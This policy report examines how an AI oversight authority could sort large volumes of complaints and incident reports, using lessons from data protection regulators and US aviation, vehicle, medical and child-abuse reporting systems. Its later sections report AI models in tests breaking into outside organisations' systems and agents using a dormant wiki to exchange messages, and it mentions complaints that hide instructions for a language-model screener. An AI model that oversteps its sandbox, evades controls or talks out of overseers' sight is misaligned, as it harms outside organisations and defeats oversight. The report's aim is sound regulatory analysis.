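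The growth in complaints is much more certain than how much of it chatbots caused. The authorities are relying on what their staff see in the files, not on a count of AI-written complaints. The EDPS figures support their explanation best, because admissible complaints did not shoot up with the total, as they should have if EU institutions had begun to treat personal data worse. The rise also came almost everywhere at once, which fits the explanation. Complaints grew by over 90 percent in Baden-Württemberg, according to heise online's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*, and submissions grew by 60 percent in Hamburg, according to MLex's *Hamburg data watchdog received 'exploding number of complaints,' 2025 report says*.

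The rise in complaints only roughly fits the timing of ChatGPT's release. In Schleswig-Holstein, ULD's *Datenschutzbericht für das Jahr 2025* (2026) shows 1,334 complaints in 2022 and 1,344 in 2023, the first full year in which people could use ChatGPT. The number rose to 1,628 in 2024 and 2,276 in 2025. Perhaps people needed time to start using chatbots for official letters, but other things changed in those years too.

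Complaints about credit agencies made up half of the increase in Hesse. They rose from 503 to 1,613, and without them the growth would have been 34 percent instead of 58. Complaints about video cameras rose by about 80 percent in both Hesse and Baden-Württemberg, and cheap cameras are a likely cause. Breach notices from companies rose by 28 percent in Hesse and 23 percent in Bavaria, and chatbots that advise complainants would not explain that rise.

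Complaints have also surged without chatbots. DutchNews' *Privacy complaints skyrocket, watchdog says it needs more staff* (2020) reports nearly 28,000 complaints to the Dutch authority in 2019, up 79 percent in a year and twice the total for 2025. The authority may have counted complaints differently then, but a new law and some publicity were evidently enough to cause a surge. An AI authority should expect a similar surge in its early years, with or without chatbots.

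Data protection authorities do not know whether chatbots bring in new complaints or only help people write ones they would have sent anyway. An AI oversight body could find out by asking on its complaint form whether the person used an AI tool and how they had heard of the body. Answers from a few thousand people would show which. Better public information about where to complain would help only if chatbots also picked it up.

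The EDPS's experience is a warning for the AI Office in particular, because the office supervises only some AI systems and a chatbot may well recommend it to anyone with a grievance about AI. The staff time that misdirected complaints take depends mostly on the reply. At 15 minutes each, 2,725 complaints would take about 680 hours, less than half of one person's working year. At two hours each, they would occupy more than three people for a year.

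### The duty to handle every complaint

The GDPR requires data protection authorities to handle every complaint, so an authority with too many can't drop the least important ones. It can choose how deeply to look into each one. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how much freedom that leaves.

In *Land Hessen* (case C-768/21, September 2024), a savings bank employee had looked up a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not kept the data or passed it on. The customer complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner and later went to court, arguing that the commissioner should have fined the bank. The Court of Justice of the EU held that an authority that finds a breach does not have to impose a fine or any other corrective measure if none is needed to remedy the breach and ensure compliance. This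 may exceptionally be the case where the company has already ended the breach and made sure it will not happen again.

An authority that decides no measure is needed avoids the last and most resource-intensive steps of a case, but its staff must first investigate what happened.

The second judgment, *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (case C-416/23, January 2025), was about a man who had sent the Austrian authority 77 complaints in about 20 months. The GDPR allows an authority to charge a fee for "excessive" requests or refuse to act on them, and the Austrian authority refused. The Court held that the rule covers complaints, but that a large number alone does not make them excessive. The authority has to show that the person intends to abuse the procedure. If it is short of staff, the member state must give it the means to handle the complaints it receives.

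The exception is therefore of little use against complaints written with AI. It targets one person who sends 77 complaints, but chatbots help thousands of people send one each. Even a complaint with invented details may come from someone who honestly believes a company has wronged them.

BayLDA suggests that the legislature go further by introducing fees for abusive complaints, barring complainants from using the courts and the authority at the same time, and giving the authority the same discretion to drop minor cases that German prosecutors have. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting complaints about access requests that plainly serve a purpose other than data protection. Any of these changes would weaken complainants' position, since a person in a dispute with an employer may also have a valid claim to see their file.

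Another new law will have the opposite effect. From 2 April 2027, authorities will normally have 15 months to deal with a complaint that involves several EU countries, with up to 12 more for very complex cases. The Bavarian authority was involved in 704 cross-border procedures in 2025, of which 101 were completed. It expects authorities to adopt similar steps and deadlines for purely national complaints, because staff find it easier to work with one set of templates.

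Article 85 of the AI Act gives AI authorities more freedom in handling complaints than data protection authorities have, and they should be careful about giving it up. An authority that promises every complainant an individual investigation and a reasoned outcome takes on much of the workload described here without being legally required to.

### How authorities cope

The Irish Commission does most of its sorting before a formal complaint exists. Staff check whether the matter concerns the person's own data, whether there may have been a breach and whether the Commission is the right authority. They then generally contact the organisation directly, which typically resolves the matter. If a complaint goes further, a fast-track unit takes it when the organisation has already explained itself well. The Commission saves work mainly by settling disputes early rather than by rejecting complaints.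 In 2025 it formally rejected or dismissed only 53 cases, equal to about 2 percent of the complaints it concluded.

Settlement suits the kinds of disputes that people bring when they can complain about breaches of their own rights. In Ireland, 42 percent of complaints were about access requests, in which people ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. Most of these stemmed from another problem, such as a soured relationship with an employer, a quarrel about money or poor customer service. The complaint usually ends once the organisation hands over the data. But if someone complains that a hiring tool rejects older applicants, the company could satisfy them with an interview and leave the tool unchanged. An AI authority should therefore check for a wider fault before it closes a settled case.

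The Dutch authority also starts with quick interventions, such as explaining the rules, mediating or persuading the organisation to change its behaviour. Linklaters reports that before going further, it weighs the effect on society and whether the problem is structural. It also deals with similar complaints together. After more than 400 complaints and tips about cookies and other tracking software, it sent over 200 warning letters to organisations whose cookie banners broke the rules. A leak at one medical laboratory produced over 400 complaints, more than half of all those about healthcare that year, but investigators had only one event to examine. An AI authority should estimate its investigative work from the number of separate faults, and use the number of complaints only to estimate the work of reading and replying.

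The EDPS relies mainly on standard letters. It answers every misdirected complaint and streamlined its replies in 2025. Authorities seem to have automated the collection of evidence more than the reading of complaints. Hesse, for example, has developed one tool that checks the websites of clubs and associations and another that analyses stolen data published on the darknet. Its commissioner still expects to have to rank cases by how badly people need protection and let lower-ranked ones wait longer.

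There is little evidence that any of this works. The Irish Commission concluded 12 percent more cases in 2025 than in 2024, and amicable resolutions in cross-border cases rose from 115 to 163. But an authority that receives 45 percent more cases has more easy ones to close, so these totals could rise even without better methods. In the Netherlands, new appeal cases rose 15 percent to a record 83, while formal complaints rose 93 percent. That is mildly reassuring about quick handling, although people who complained late in the year may not yet have had a decision to challenge.

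More complaints have not so far led to more penalties. Hesse imposed 47 fines in both 2024 and 2025, so the number of fines per 1,000 complaints fell from about 12 to 8. Fines take time to impose, and some for 2025 complaints may still come. Most organisations in Hesse also correct a fault as soon as the authority points it out. This helps the complainant, but it may do as little to deter other companies as Norway's practice of warning first.

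Thresholds can also be too strict, and a fall in complaints may mean only that people have given up. noyb (2023), a privacy group that campaigns for stricter enforcement, cites a 2021 finding by the Dutch National Ombudsman that the Dutch data protection authority's complaint handling seemed particularly focused on keeping complaints away. The authority promised to follow the Ombudsman's recommendations, but a year later the Ombudsman was still concerned about backlogs and long waits.

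An AI authority could test its methods for handling minor complaints. It could choose at random whether staff send the company a standard letter or telephone it, then record the hours spent, whether the company corrected the fault and whether the complainant contacted the authority again. With several thousand complaints a year, it would have a usable answer within months.

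## How agencies sort very large numbers of reports

Ireland's Data Protection Commission received about 16,000 submissions in 2025. Four American reporting systems, which cover aviation, vehicles, medical products and the sexual abuse of children online, each receive between 76,000 and 21 million reports a year. Their staff can investigate only a small part of these reports. Each system chooses which ones to investigate differently, and auditors, researchers or journalists have described where each system failed.

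### Aviation: two readers for every report

In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood air traffic control and crashed into a mountain. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but according to Connell (2016), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, they had no way to share their experience with other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of such close calls for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers and mechanics report voluntarily and in confidence. If they report an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty.

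NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed in September 2025, estimates about 126,000 aviation reports a year, of which airlines forward 85 percent electronically. Two analysts with long experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They decide how urgently to process it, combine reports about the same event into one record, and send an alert if they see a hazard. They then pick some reports for full analysis, which may include phoning the person who submitted the report. Fewer than 20 percent of reports reach the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

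This takes few people. Some years ago, InvestigateWest reported that the team had about ten part-time experts. NASA now pays a contractor about $3 million a year, including $2.84 million for labour, which comes to roughly $23 per report. If a specialist costs $150,000 to $200,000 a year, the labour budget would pay for 14 to 19 people, or one for every 6,700 to 8,900 reports. By comparison, the Irish regulator concluded about 40 cases per employee. NASA's analysts can handle so many reports because they don't investigate, decide who was at fault or owe anyone an outcome.

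They also can't make anyone act. Connell counted 2,212 alerts from 2006 to 2015, and 42 percent of them drew a response. In about a third of those responses, the recipient had acted or begun to act because of the alert. That is about 300 alerts, or 14 percent of the total, though other recipients may have fixed a problem without replying.

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) found that people had reported more than 18 close calls a year between aeroplanes and helicopters there. The reports described helicopters flying too high and the difficulty of combining two controllers' jobs. One controller was doing both jobs on the night of the accident, although enough staff were present to separate them, according to *On The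 NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

The warnings were spread over six reporting systems, including NASA's, and not everyone with a stake in them could see them all. There was no standard definition of a close encounter. Tracking data showed 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet, far more than anyone reported. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* faults the FAA for failing to analyse the available data sufficiently or correct the problem in time. Having more people read reports at NASA would probably not have prevented the crash. An AI authority could fail in the same way if complaints about a model go to one office, incident reports to another and insiders' tips to a third, and nobody is responsible for combining them.

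### Vehicles: from one screener to a scoring system

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) takes complaints from car owners about possible defects. The volume has hardly changed in a decade. NHTSA received 78,000 complaints in 2014, 75,267 in 2019 and 76,304 in the year to March 2026. The last figure is the sum of the latest four quarters in NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*.

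In 2014, one employee at NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, was the first to read every complaint. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015) reports that he received about 330 a day and passed on 10 percent. Grigorian and Englund's *DOT Issues Scathing Internal Report of NHTSA's Defect Investigation Processes* notes that eight advanced screeners then reviewed those. The first screener spent about half his day on other work, according to an audit quoted in Consumerist's *Another Report Finds NHTSA Failed To Hold Automakers Responsible For Defects* (2015). In an eight-hour day, that left him at most about 44 seconds per complaint.

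The auditors were examining how NHTSA had handled a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine of General Motors cars while they were moving. The agency had received 9,266 complaints about the affected vehicles before it acted, including three that indicated a death. One owner wrote that the car would shut off while moving at the slightest touch of the switch.

NHTSA then reorganised. DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) shows that staff in the relevant divisions rose from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021. In 2019, 43 percent of complaints raised issues that needed a substantive review. If investigators see a possible defect, they give it a colour based on its severity and frequency, with red the worst, and a score that ranks it against other open issues. The most serious issues go to a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting, after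 which the director decides whether to open an investigation.

The auditors found that staff often skipped the scoring. Of 182 issues under review in September 2021, 74 had no ranking score, including allegations of fires and fuel leaks. The auditors followed ten of the highest-ranked issues and found that the office was still reviewing five of them eight months later, including three red ones. No rule required the office to open an investigation into a red issue or specified which topics were important enough for the weekly meeting. Staff said that press attention could make a topic important.

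Investigations were also slow, and 33 of the 35 that the auditors sampled missed their targets. Preliminary evaluations, which should take 120 days, had been open for an average of 617 days in the 2018–2019 sample and 296 days in the small 2021 sample. Staff blamed the large volume of correspondence, extensions for manufacturers and the time managers spent wording refusals tactfully. In one case, the office waited because it understood from a conversation with a manufacturer that the company would soon act, but four months later the manufacturer had done nothing and could not recall the conversation.

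The number of preliminary evaluations stayed at 17 or 18 a year while staff grew by 63 percent. The extra staff may still have helped, because manufacturers often recall vehicles before the office opens a formal case. But the figures suggest that an authority can hire many more people to read complaints and still have the same queue of cases waiting for investigation. An AI authority should base the number of people it hires to read complaints on how many cases its investigators can take.

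NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* shows staffing across the whole agency falling from 782 full-time equivalents in 2025 to 590 in 2026, with 544 requested for 2027.

### Medical products: companies do the first sorting

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year about medical devices and a similar number about drugs. Most come from manufacturers, which sort them first. A drug company must report a side effect within 15 days if it is both serious and unexpected, and can send most others in periodic batches. A device maker normally has 30 days to report a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction, but only five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public.

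This lets FDA reviewers focus on the urgent stream, but it depends on the companies' judgement and on how the remaining reports are handled. For about two decades, the FDA allowed some device makers to send summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports, and it kept the summaries out of its public database. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. Surgeons who checked the public figures would have thought staplers were very safe. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published the old records.

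An AI authority may want to accept summaries of routine faults, which are a reasonable way to save reading time. It would have to count the summarised incidents alongside the rest, since a well-known fault can still happen far too often.

### Child abuse tips: 21 million reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, where American law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which the public sent about 170,000. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of the total. NCMEC escalated over 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

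Analysts could not look at every file, so they label an image or video once, and software uses a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to recognise it whenever another company reports it. About 62 percent of the 55.7 million images and videos that companies sent in 2025 were repeats. Pictures of one child have appeared 1.4 million times over 20 years. Filtering out the repeats lets analysts look for children who may still be suffering abuse.

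NCMEC also separates reports by how much the police can do with them. A "referral" usually contains details of the user and a possible location, while an "informational" report lacks these details or concerns a viral image. More than a tenth of company reports in 2025 did not contain enough information to show where the offence took place. Amazon's AI division alone sent over 1.1 million reports about material it had detected in AI training data. None of these reports contained information that could identify an offender or victim.

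Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford University interviewed 66 people who work with these reports for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). Police officers said they could not tell which reports to pursue first, because two tips may look the same on paper even when one leads to an old picture and the other to a man who is abusing a child. Many companies filled in their reports poorly, and NCMEC struggled to hire and keep the engineers who could improve its systems. Some companies also failed to state whether an employee had looked at the file, and without that statement the police may need a warrant to open it.

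Some of this has changed. NCMEC now lets companies bundle reports about the same viral material, which helped cut the total from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. The REPORT Act of 2024 requires companies to keep the evidence for a year instead of 90 days, and to report child sex trafficking and online enticement. In 2025, reports of trafficking rose by 323 percent and reports of enticement by 158 percent. Most of the increase probably reflects the new duty to report, and NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns against reading such figures as a measure of how many children suffer abuse.

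NCMEC publishes the names of companies whose reports too often lack a location. In early 2026 it saw significant improvements from three of the twelve companies on its list, including Amazon's AI division. An AI authority could do the same for incident reports with almost no extra staff. A better initial form also saves later readers from having to write back for missing facts.

### Why most flagged reports are false alarms

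When only a few reports are serious, even an accurate screen flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose an AI authority receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 1 percent, or 100, are serious. Suppose also that its screen, whether a person or a program, catches 90 percent of the serious reports and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 90 serious reports and 495 others, 585 in all. Only 15 percent of the flagged reports would be serious, and the 9,415 set aside would include 10 serious ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem because the result depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of all reports that are serious.

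An authority can reduce misses by flagging more reports, or by using two screens and reading every report that either one flags. The table assumes that a program does the screening and that a person spends ten minutes on each flagged report.

| Method | Reports a person reads | Serious reports missed | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 10,000 | 0 | 1,667 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 585 | 10 | 98 |
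| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 20% | 2,079 | 1 | 347 |
| Two independent screens of the 90% kind | 1,064 | 1 | 177 |

The first screen saves about one person's working year and costs ten missed cases. The more cautious one in the third row takes 249 more hours and finds nine more serious reports, which is about 28 hours for each. If one of the nine concerns a chatbot that encourages suicide, that is cheap. An authority with fewer than 10,000 reports may do best to have people read them all, as NASA does with more than ten times as many. (The first row flatters human readers, of course. NHTSA's screener had every complaint in front of him too.)

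The advantage of two screens in the last row depends on the screens making different mistakes. Two programs built on the same language model will tend to miss the same badly worded letters. A program and an experienced reader are more likely to catch each other's errors.

The share of false alarms also grows when more minor complaints arrive. If chatbots help people send another 10,000 minor complaints and the number of serious ones stays at 100, the first screen flags 1,085 reports, of which only 8 percent are serious. Staff who find nothing serious in eleven of every twelve flagged reports may start to read them less carefully.

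### Finding a pattern in weak reports

A drug regulator can rarely tell from a single report whether a drug made someone ill, because the patient may have had another illness or taken several medicines. But if reports about one drug mention the same unusual illness much more often than reports about other drugs do, the drug is worth a closer look. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) measures this by comparing the share of a drug's reports that mention a given harm with the same share for all other drugs.

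An AI authority could apply it to complaints. Here are 10,000 invented ones, 400 of them about a companion chatbot.

| | Self-harm | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| All other products | c = 96 | d = 9,504 | 9,600 |

PRR = a/(a + b) ÷ c/(c + d) = 12/400 ÷ 96/9,600 = 3% ÷ 1% = 3

Self-harm is three times as common in complaints about this chatbot as in complaints about other products. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) tested the method on British drug reports. They treated a combination of drug and reaction as a possible signal if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which rules out most chance results. The chatbot meets all three conditions. In the British data, the antibiotic rifabutin had a PRR of 586 for uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, which was mentioned in 41 of 55 reports about rifabutin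 and 754 of 592,712 reports about other drugs.

Few signals are that clear, and the ratio is easy to distort. In the examples below, the chatbot is no safer or more dangerous than before.

| What happens | Chatbot's share | Other products' share | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0% | 1.0% | 3.0 |
| Six of the 12 reports turn out to be duplicates | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| A news story prompts 60 more self-harm reports about it | 15.7% | 1.0% | 15.7 |
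| An outage prompts 1,600 minor complaints about it | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6 |
| A scandal prompts 300 self-harm reports about a rival | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.75 |

Duplicates are common because a user, a parent, a journalist and the company may all report the same event. The authority has to merge them before it calculates anything, as NASA does. It can also leave out complaints about outages and prices, and recalculate the ratio without the rival that is in the news. Over-reporting after a news story is harder to correct. Staff can compare reports from before and after the story, but some of the later ones will be from people who had a real problem and hadn't known where to report it.

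The PRR does not measure how risky a product is, because it does not account for how many people use it. A chatbot with 12 self-harm reports may have 5,000 users or 50 million. A product that causes every kind of harm more often than its competitors could still have an ordinary PRR for each harm, because the PRR depends only on the share of reports that each harm makes up.

Small numbers of reports can also cause false alarms. If an authority checks 1,000 combinations of product and harm, and each has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, it will get about 20 alarms even if nothing is wrong. The FDA's methods remove many of these by adjusting ratios based on very few reports towards 1. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2015) found that NHTSA had never worked out what its statistical tests would show if there were no defects, so it could not tell a trend from random variation.

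An AI authority would need one analyst who understands these methods and staff who code each report consistently. At first it will have too few reports for most calculations, and a staff member who remembers last month's reports may notice a pattern before it shows up in the statistics.

### When one report is enough

A proportional reporting ratio (PRR) needs at least three cases before it means much. Some harms need attention sooner, so drug regulators list them in advance. The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of designated medical events, such as aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. These illnesses are rare and serious, and drugs often cause them, so staff look at even a single report.

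The other systems do the same. NASA's analysts first flag hazards for immediate action, according to NASA's *About Our Staff*. From January 2015 to June 2016, they received about 139,000 reports and issued 164 alerts, 59 of them urgent. NCMEC sends cases of imminent danger to the police without waiting for a second report.

An AI authority could write its own list, which might include a death linked to a chatbot's advice, a model helping someone make a biological weapon, the theft of a frontier model, and a developer's discovery that its model had evaded safety controls. One credible report of any of these should reach a specialist the same day, even if it has a low score or is poorly written. Other reports can wait for the weekly ranking.

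The rule must also specify what happens after a report is sorted. NHTSA's red score had little effect because nobody was required to act on it. A better version would name the person who decides whether to open a case, give that person two days, and require a written reason for not opening one.

NASA's five working days would be too slow for such reports, because five working days normally span a weekend and so use up the seven days that a market surveillance authority has to act on a serious incident report. Someone has to check the urgent inbox every day of the year. Keeping one person on duty each day takes 1.7 full-time equivalents, at about 220 working days per person. On most days nothing urgent will arrive, and the same people can read ordinary complaints.

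### What tests of language models have measured

Language models can read a complaint in seconds, and an authority short of staff will want to use them. The important figure for a sorting tool is the share of serious reports it misses. Most work published on these systems in 2025 and 2026 has been about other things.

In June 2025, the FDA gave its staff a language model called Elsa and said it could be used to summarise side-effect reports. The announcement did not include an error rate. The following month, employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a set of conference slides, describes using language models on NASA's reports to study how people respond well to problems in flight. Because this research uses past reports, a mistake might lead to a wrong finding but would not delay a warning.

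The restaurant study by Bhat and colleagues comes closer. Their system used a language model to sort online reviews and missed one of eight closures, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 50 percent. For programs that look for sudden spikes in vehicle complaints, it's hard even to say which alarms were right, because many recalls happen without a spike and many spikes never lead to a recall.

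NASA has been careful about automated processing. When it asked for comments on its reporting system in 2025, it received 640. One recommended using language models to summarise reports, and another warned that automated processing would harm aviation safety if it could not guarantee anonymity. NASA replied that it and the FAA were considering better processing techniques if they had the resources. Insiders who report on an AI developer would have even more reason to worry about anonymity if the authority used that developer's own model to process their tips.

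Checking a random sample of the reports that a screen sets aside is a poor way to test the screen when serious reports are rare. In the example with 10,000 reports, 10 of the 9,415 rejected ones are serious. If staff read a random 500 of those rejected reports, there is a 58 percent chance that they find no serious ones and conclude that the screen is perfect. They would have to read about 2,800 to find three serious reports on average.

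Testing the screen on reports that experts already know to be serious takes much less work. If it catches all of 300, the authority can be fairly sure that it misses no more than 1 percent of cases like them. A new authority won't have 300 serious cases, but the EU's 27 member states could pool theirs, and experienced staff could write realistic ones. The set should include confused letters, letters in languages with few speakers, and letters that mention the serious fact only in the last line. The authority should keep the set secret from the supplier and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

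Until a screen has passed such a test, the authority can use it to set the order in which people read reports without letting it discard any. A mistake then delays a report instead of losing it. This saves no reading time at first, though summaries and merging duplicates may save some. NCMEC has been able to automate more because matching hashes is a narrower task. Software can tell very reliably whether two pictures are the same, but deciding whether a complaint describes a danger, or what to leave out of a summary, takes judgement.

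### Attempts to game the sorting

People who know how an authority sorts reports will write theirs to fit its criteria. Someone who wants a refund from a chatbot company may add that the chatbot made them think of suicide, because that gets a reply the same day. Some will do this on the advice of another chatbot. People can also hide instructions in a complaint for a language model to rate it as urgent. The authority should not let a program that reads complaints close or escalate a case by itself, and after every escalation it should first do a quick check of the facts. It shouldn't punish people whose fears turn out to be wrong, because that will discourage others from reporting real problems.

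Companies have more to gain from influencing how their reports are sorted, and the easiest way is to choose a mild category on the form. Lalani and colleagues (2021) found many device reports sent to the FDA in which the patient had died but the manufacturer had filed the case as an injury or a malfunction. The FDA reviews reports in the death category more closely. An AI authority should therefore sort by what the text describes as well as by the box the company ticked. A language model could be useful for this even if it is far from perfect, since it only has to find reports that mention a death but are filed under another category.

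A company can also hide a serious report among trivial ones. In the PRR table, 1,600 extra complaints about a harmless outage hid a real excess of self-harm reports. A developer could get the same effect by putting a complaint button next to every minor error message. Much of the flooding will be innocent, because a company that fears a fine for missing an incident has good reason to report anything that might be one. Amazon's 1.1 million reports of material in training data may have met its legal duty, but they gave the police nothing to follow up.

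Rivals and campaigners may also send complaints in bulk. A sudden run of similar letters is easy to spot, but it could come from a competitor's campaign or from 300 people harmed by the same update. The authority can phone ten of the senders, chosen at random, and ask what happened. That would take an afternoon and be a better guide than the number of letters.

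## What has been reported about AI so far

NHTSA can expect about 76,000 complaints next year because it has received roughly that many every year for a decade. AI authorities have far less evidence for such a forecast, and it comes mainly from databases that draw on press reports and from a few serious incidents that became known in the summer of 2026.

### Incident databases

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. Software collects news reports, classifies them and groups those about the same event. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that the monitor had about 2,700 records for 2024, 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 6,900 records, 50 percent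 more than in 2025. The paper warns that incidents may not have grown as fast as the records, because press coverage and the monitor's methods also change.

The AI Incident Database relies more on people. It accepts cases from the public and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the database includes any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, whereas the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. The database also hosts several schemes for classifying cases, but nobody has applied any of them to every case, so a planner can't use them to work out what share of all its cases were serious.

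An authority cannot use any of these databases to estimate how many compulsory reports to expect, because many press stories concern events that no company has to report. For example, when a criminal clones a voice to defraud a pensioner, the maker of the cloning tool normally has no duty to report it under Article 73 of the AI Act, because the tool is not a high-risk system.

Compulsory reporting will also bring in events that never make the news. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes draft Commission guidance under which providers must report an incident even if the link between the system and the harm is indirect. For example, a provider must report it when a diagnostic tool gets an analysis wrong and a patient suffers because a doctor relied on it.

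Suppose that 92 of the OECD's 4,600 records for 2025 (2 percent) described events that a provider would have to report under the full rules. Nobody knows what share of such events the press covers. Authorities should expect 920 reports a year if it covers one in ten, and 18,400 if it covers one in 200.

The total also depends on whether authorities count a recurring failure as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If a diagnostic tool makes the same mistake in 40 hospitals, a newspaper may run one story while the provider files 40 reports.

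Press records are more useful for checking whether companies report what they should. Staff could compare each new record with the reports they have received and ask the company about any incident it hasn't reported. At five minutes per record, checking 6,900 records a year would take 575 hours, about a third of one person's working time.

### Models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 two developers disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the first of these intrusions and announced it on 16 July. It could tell that the intruder was an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, but it didn't know whose. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Hugging Face alerted the authorities before it found out whose agent it was.

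OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability in what was meant to be a closed environment. The models included its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a research prototype that it never intended to release.

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, starting in April. The company began its search on 23 July, found the incidents the next day, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

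Only six of the test runs, or about one in 23,500, affected an outside organisation. An authority could not have found them by reading every run, which would have required nearly seven people for a year at five minutes per run. It can instead require the developer to search its own records, then check whether the search finds cases the authority already knows about.

More cases came to light in the following weeks.

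| Incident | When it took place | Who found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models | July | Hugging Face and OpenAI | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents' use of a dormant German wiki to exchange messages | Spring | Outside researchers | Around the start of September |
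| OpenAI agents' alleged targeting of RubyGems, a software registry | May | Outside researchers | Mid-September |

OpenAI says its agents used the RubyGems registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation that they tried to exploit security flaws. It did confirm the German wiki case, in which the agents wrote about 18,000 posts over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters' finding that the company's leaders knew of the case for weeks before saying anything publicly.

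In three of the four rows, outsiders found or helped find the incident. Tips from insiders and complaints from other companies may therefore matter as much as developers' own reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite similar evidence from ordinary faults in cloud services for generative AI, where people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Hugging Face had no reason to contact an AI regulator until it knew that a developer's test had caused the attack. Cybersecurity agencies may hear of such cases first, so an AI authority needs an arrangement with them.

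### Whether the law required a report

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that nobody knew how to apply this to a test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment but affected real systems. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that the Commission would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty.

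Legal commentators disagree too. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably applies. The exemption would be easier to claim for a breach that involved only an unreleased prototype.

The wiki case raises a separate problem, because only serious incidents must be reported. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. As The Next Web points out, neither deadline clearly applies to a model that behaves in an unintended way but does no damage.

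American state law may require even less. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models evaded controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone, and the higher risk is harder still to show. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably did not require a report.

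OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Sources conflict on whether it reported the wiki incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says it did not, while The Next Web quotes a named Commission spokesperson who confirmed that a report had arrived. The spokesperson's account is the stronger evidence, although he would not say when OpenAI sent the report. Euractiv also reports that by 18 September the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, which the AI Office already knew about.

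In October the EU was investigating both developers, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers still disputed whether the Act applied.

If an authority decides whether a company had to file a report before reading it, it could lose weeks on the most dangerous cases. It can instead let companies report without conceding that they had to, send each report to a technical specialist at once, and have a lawyer work on the question in the meantime.

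### Why grave reports come in clusters

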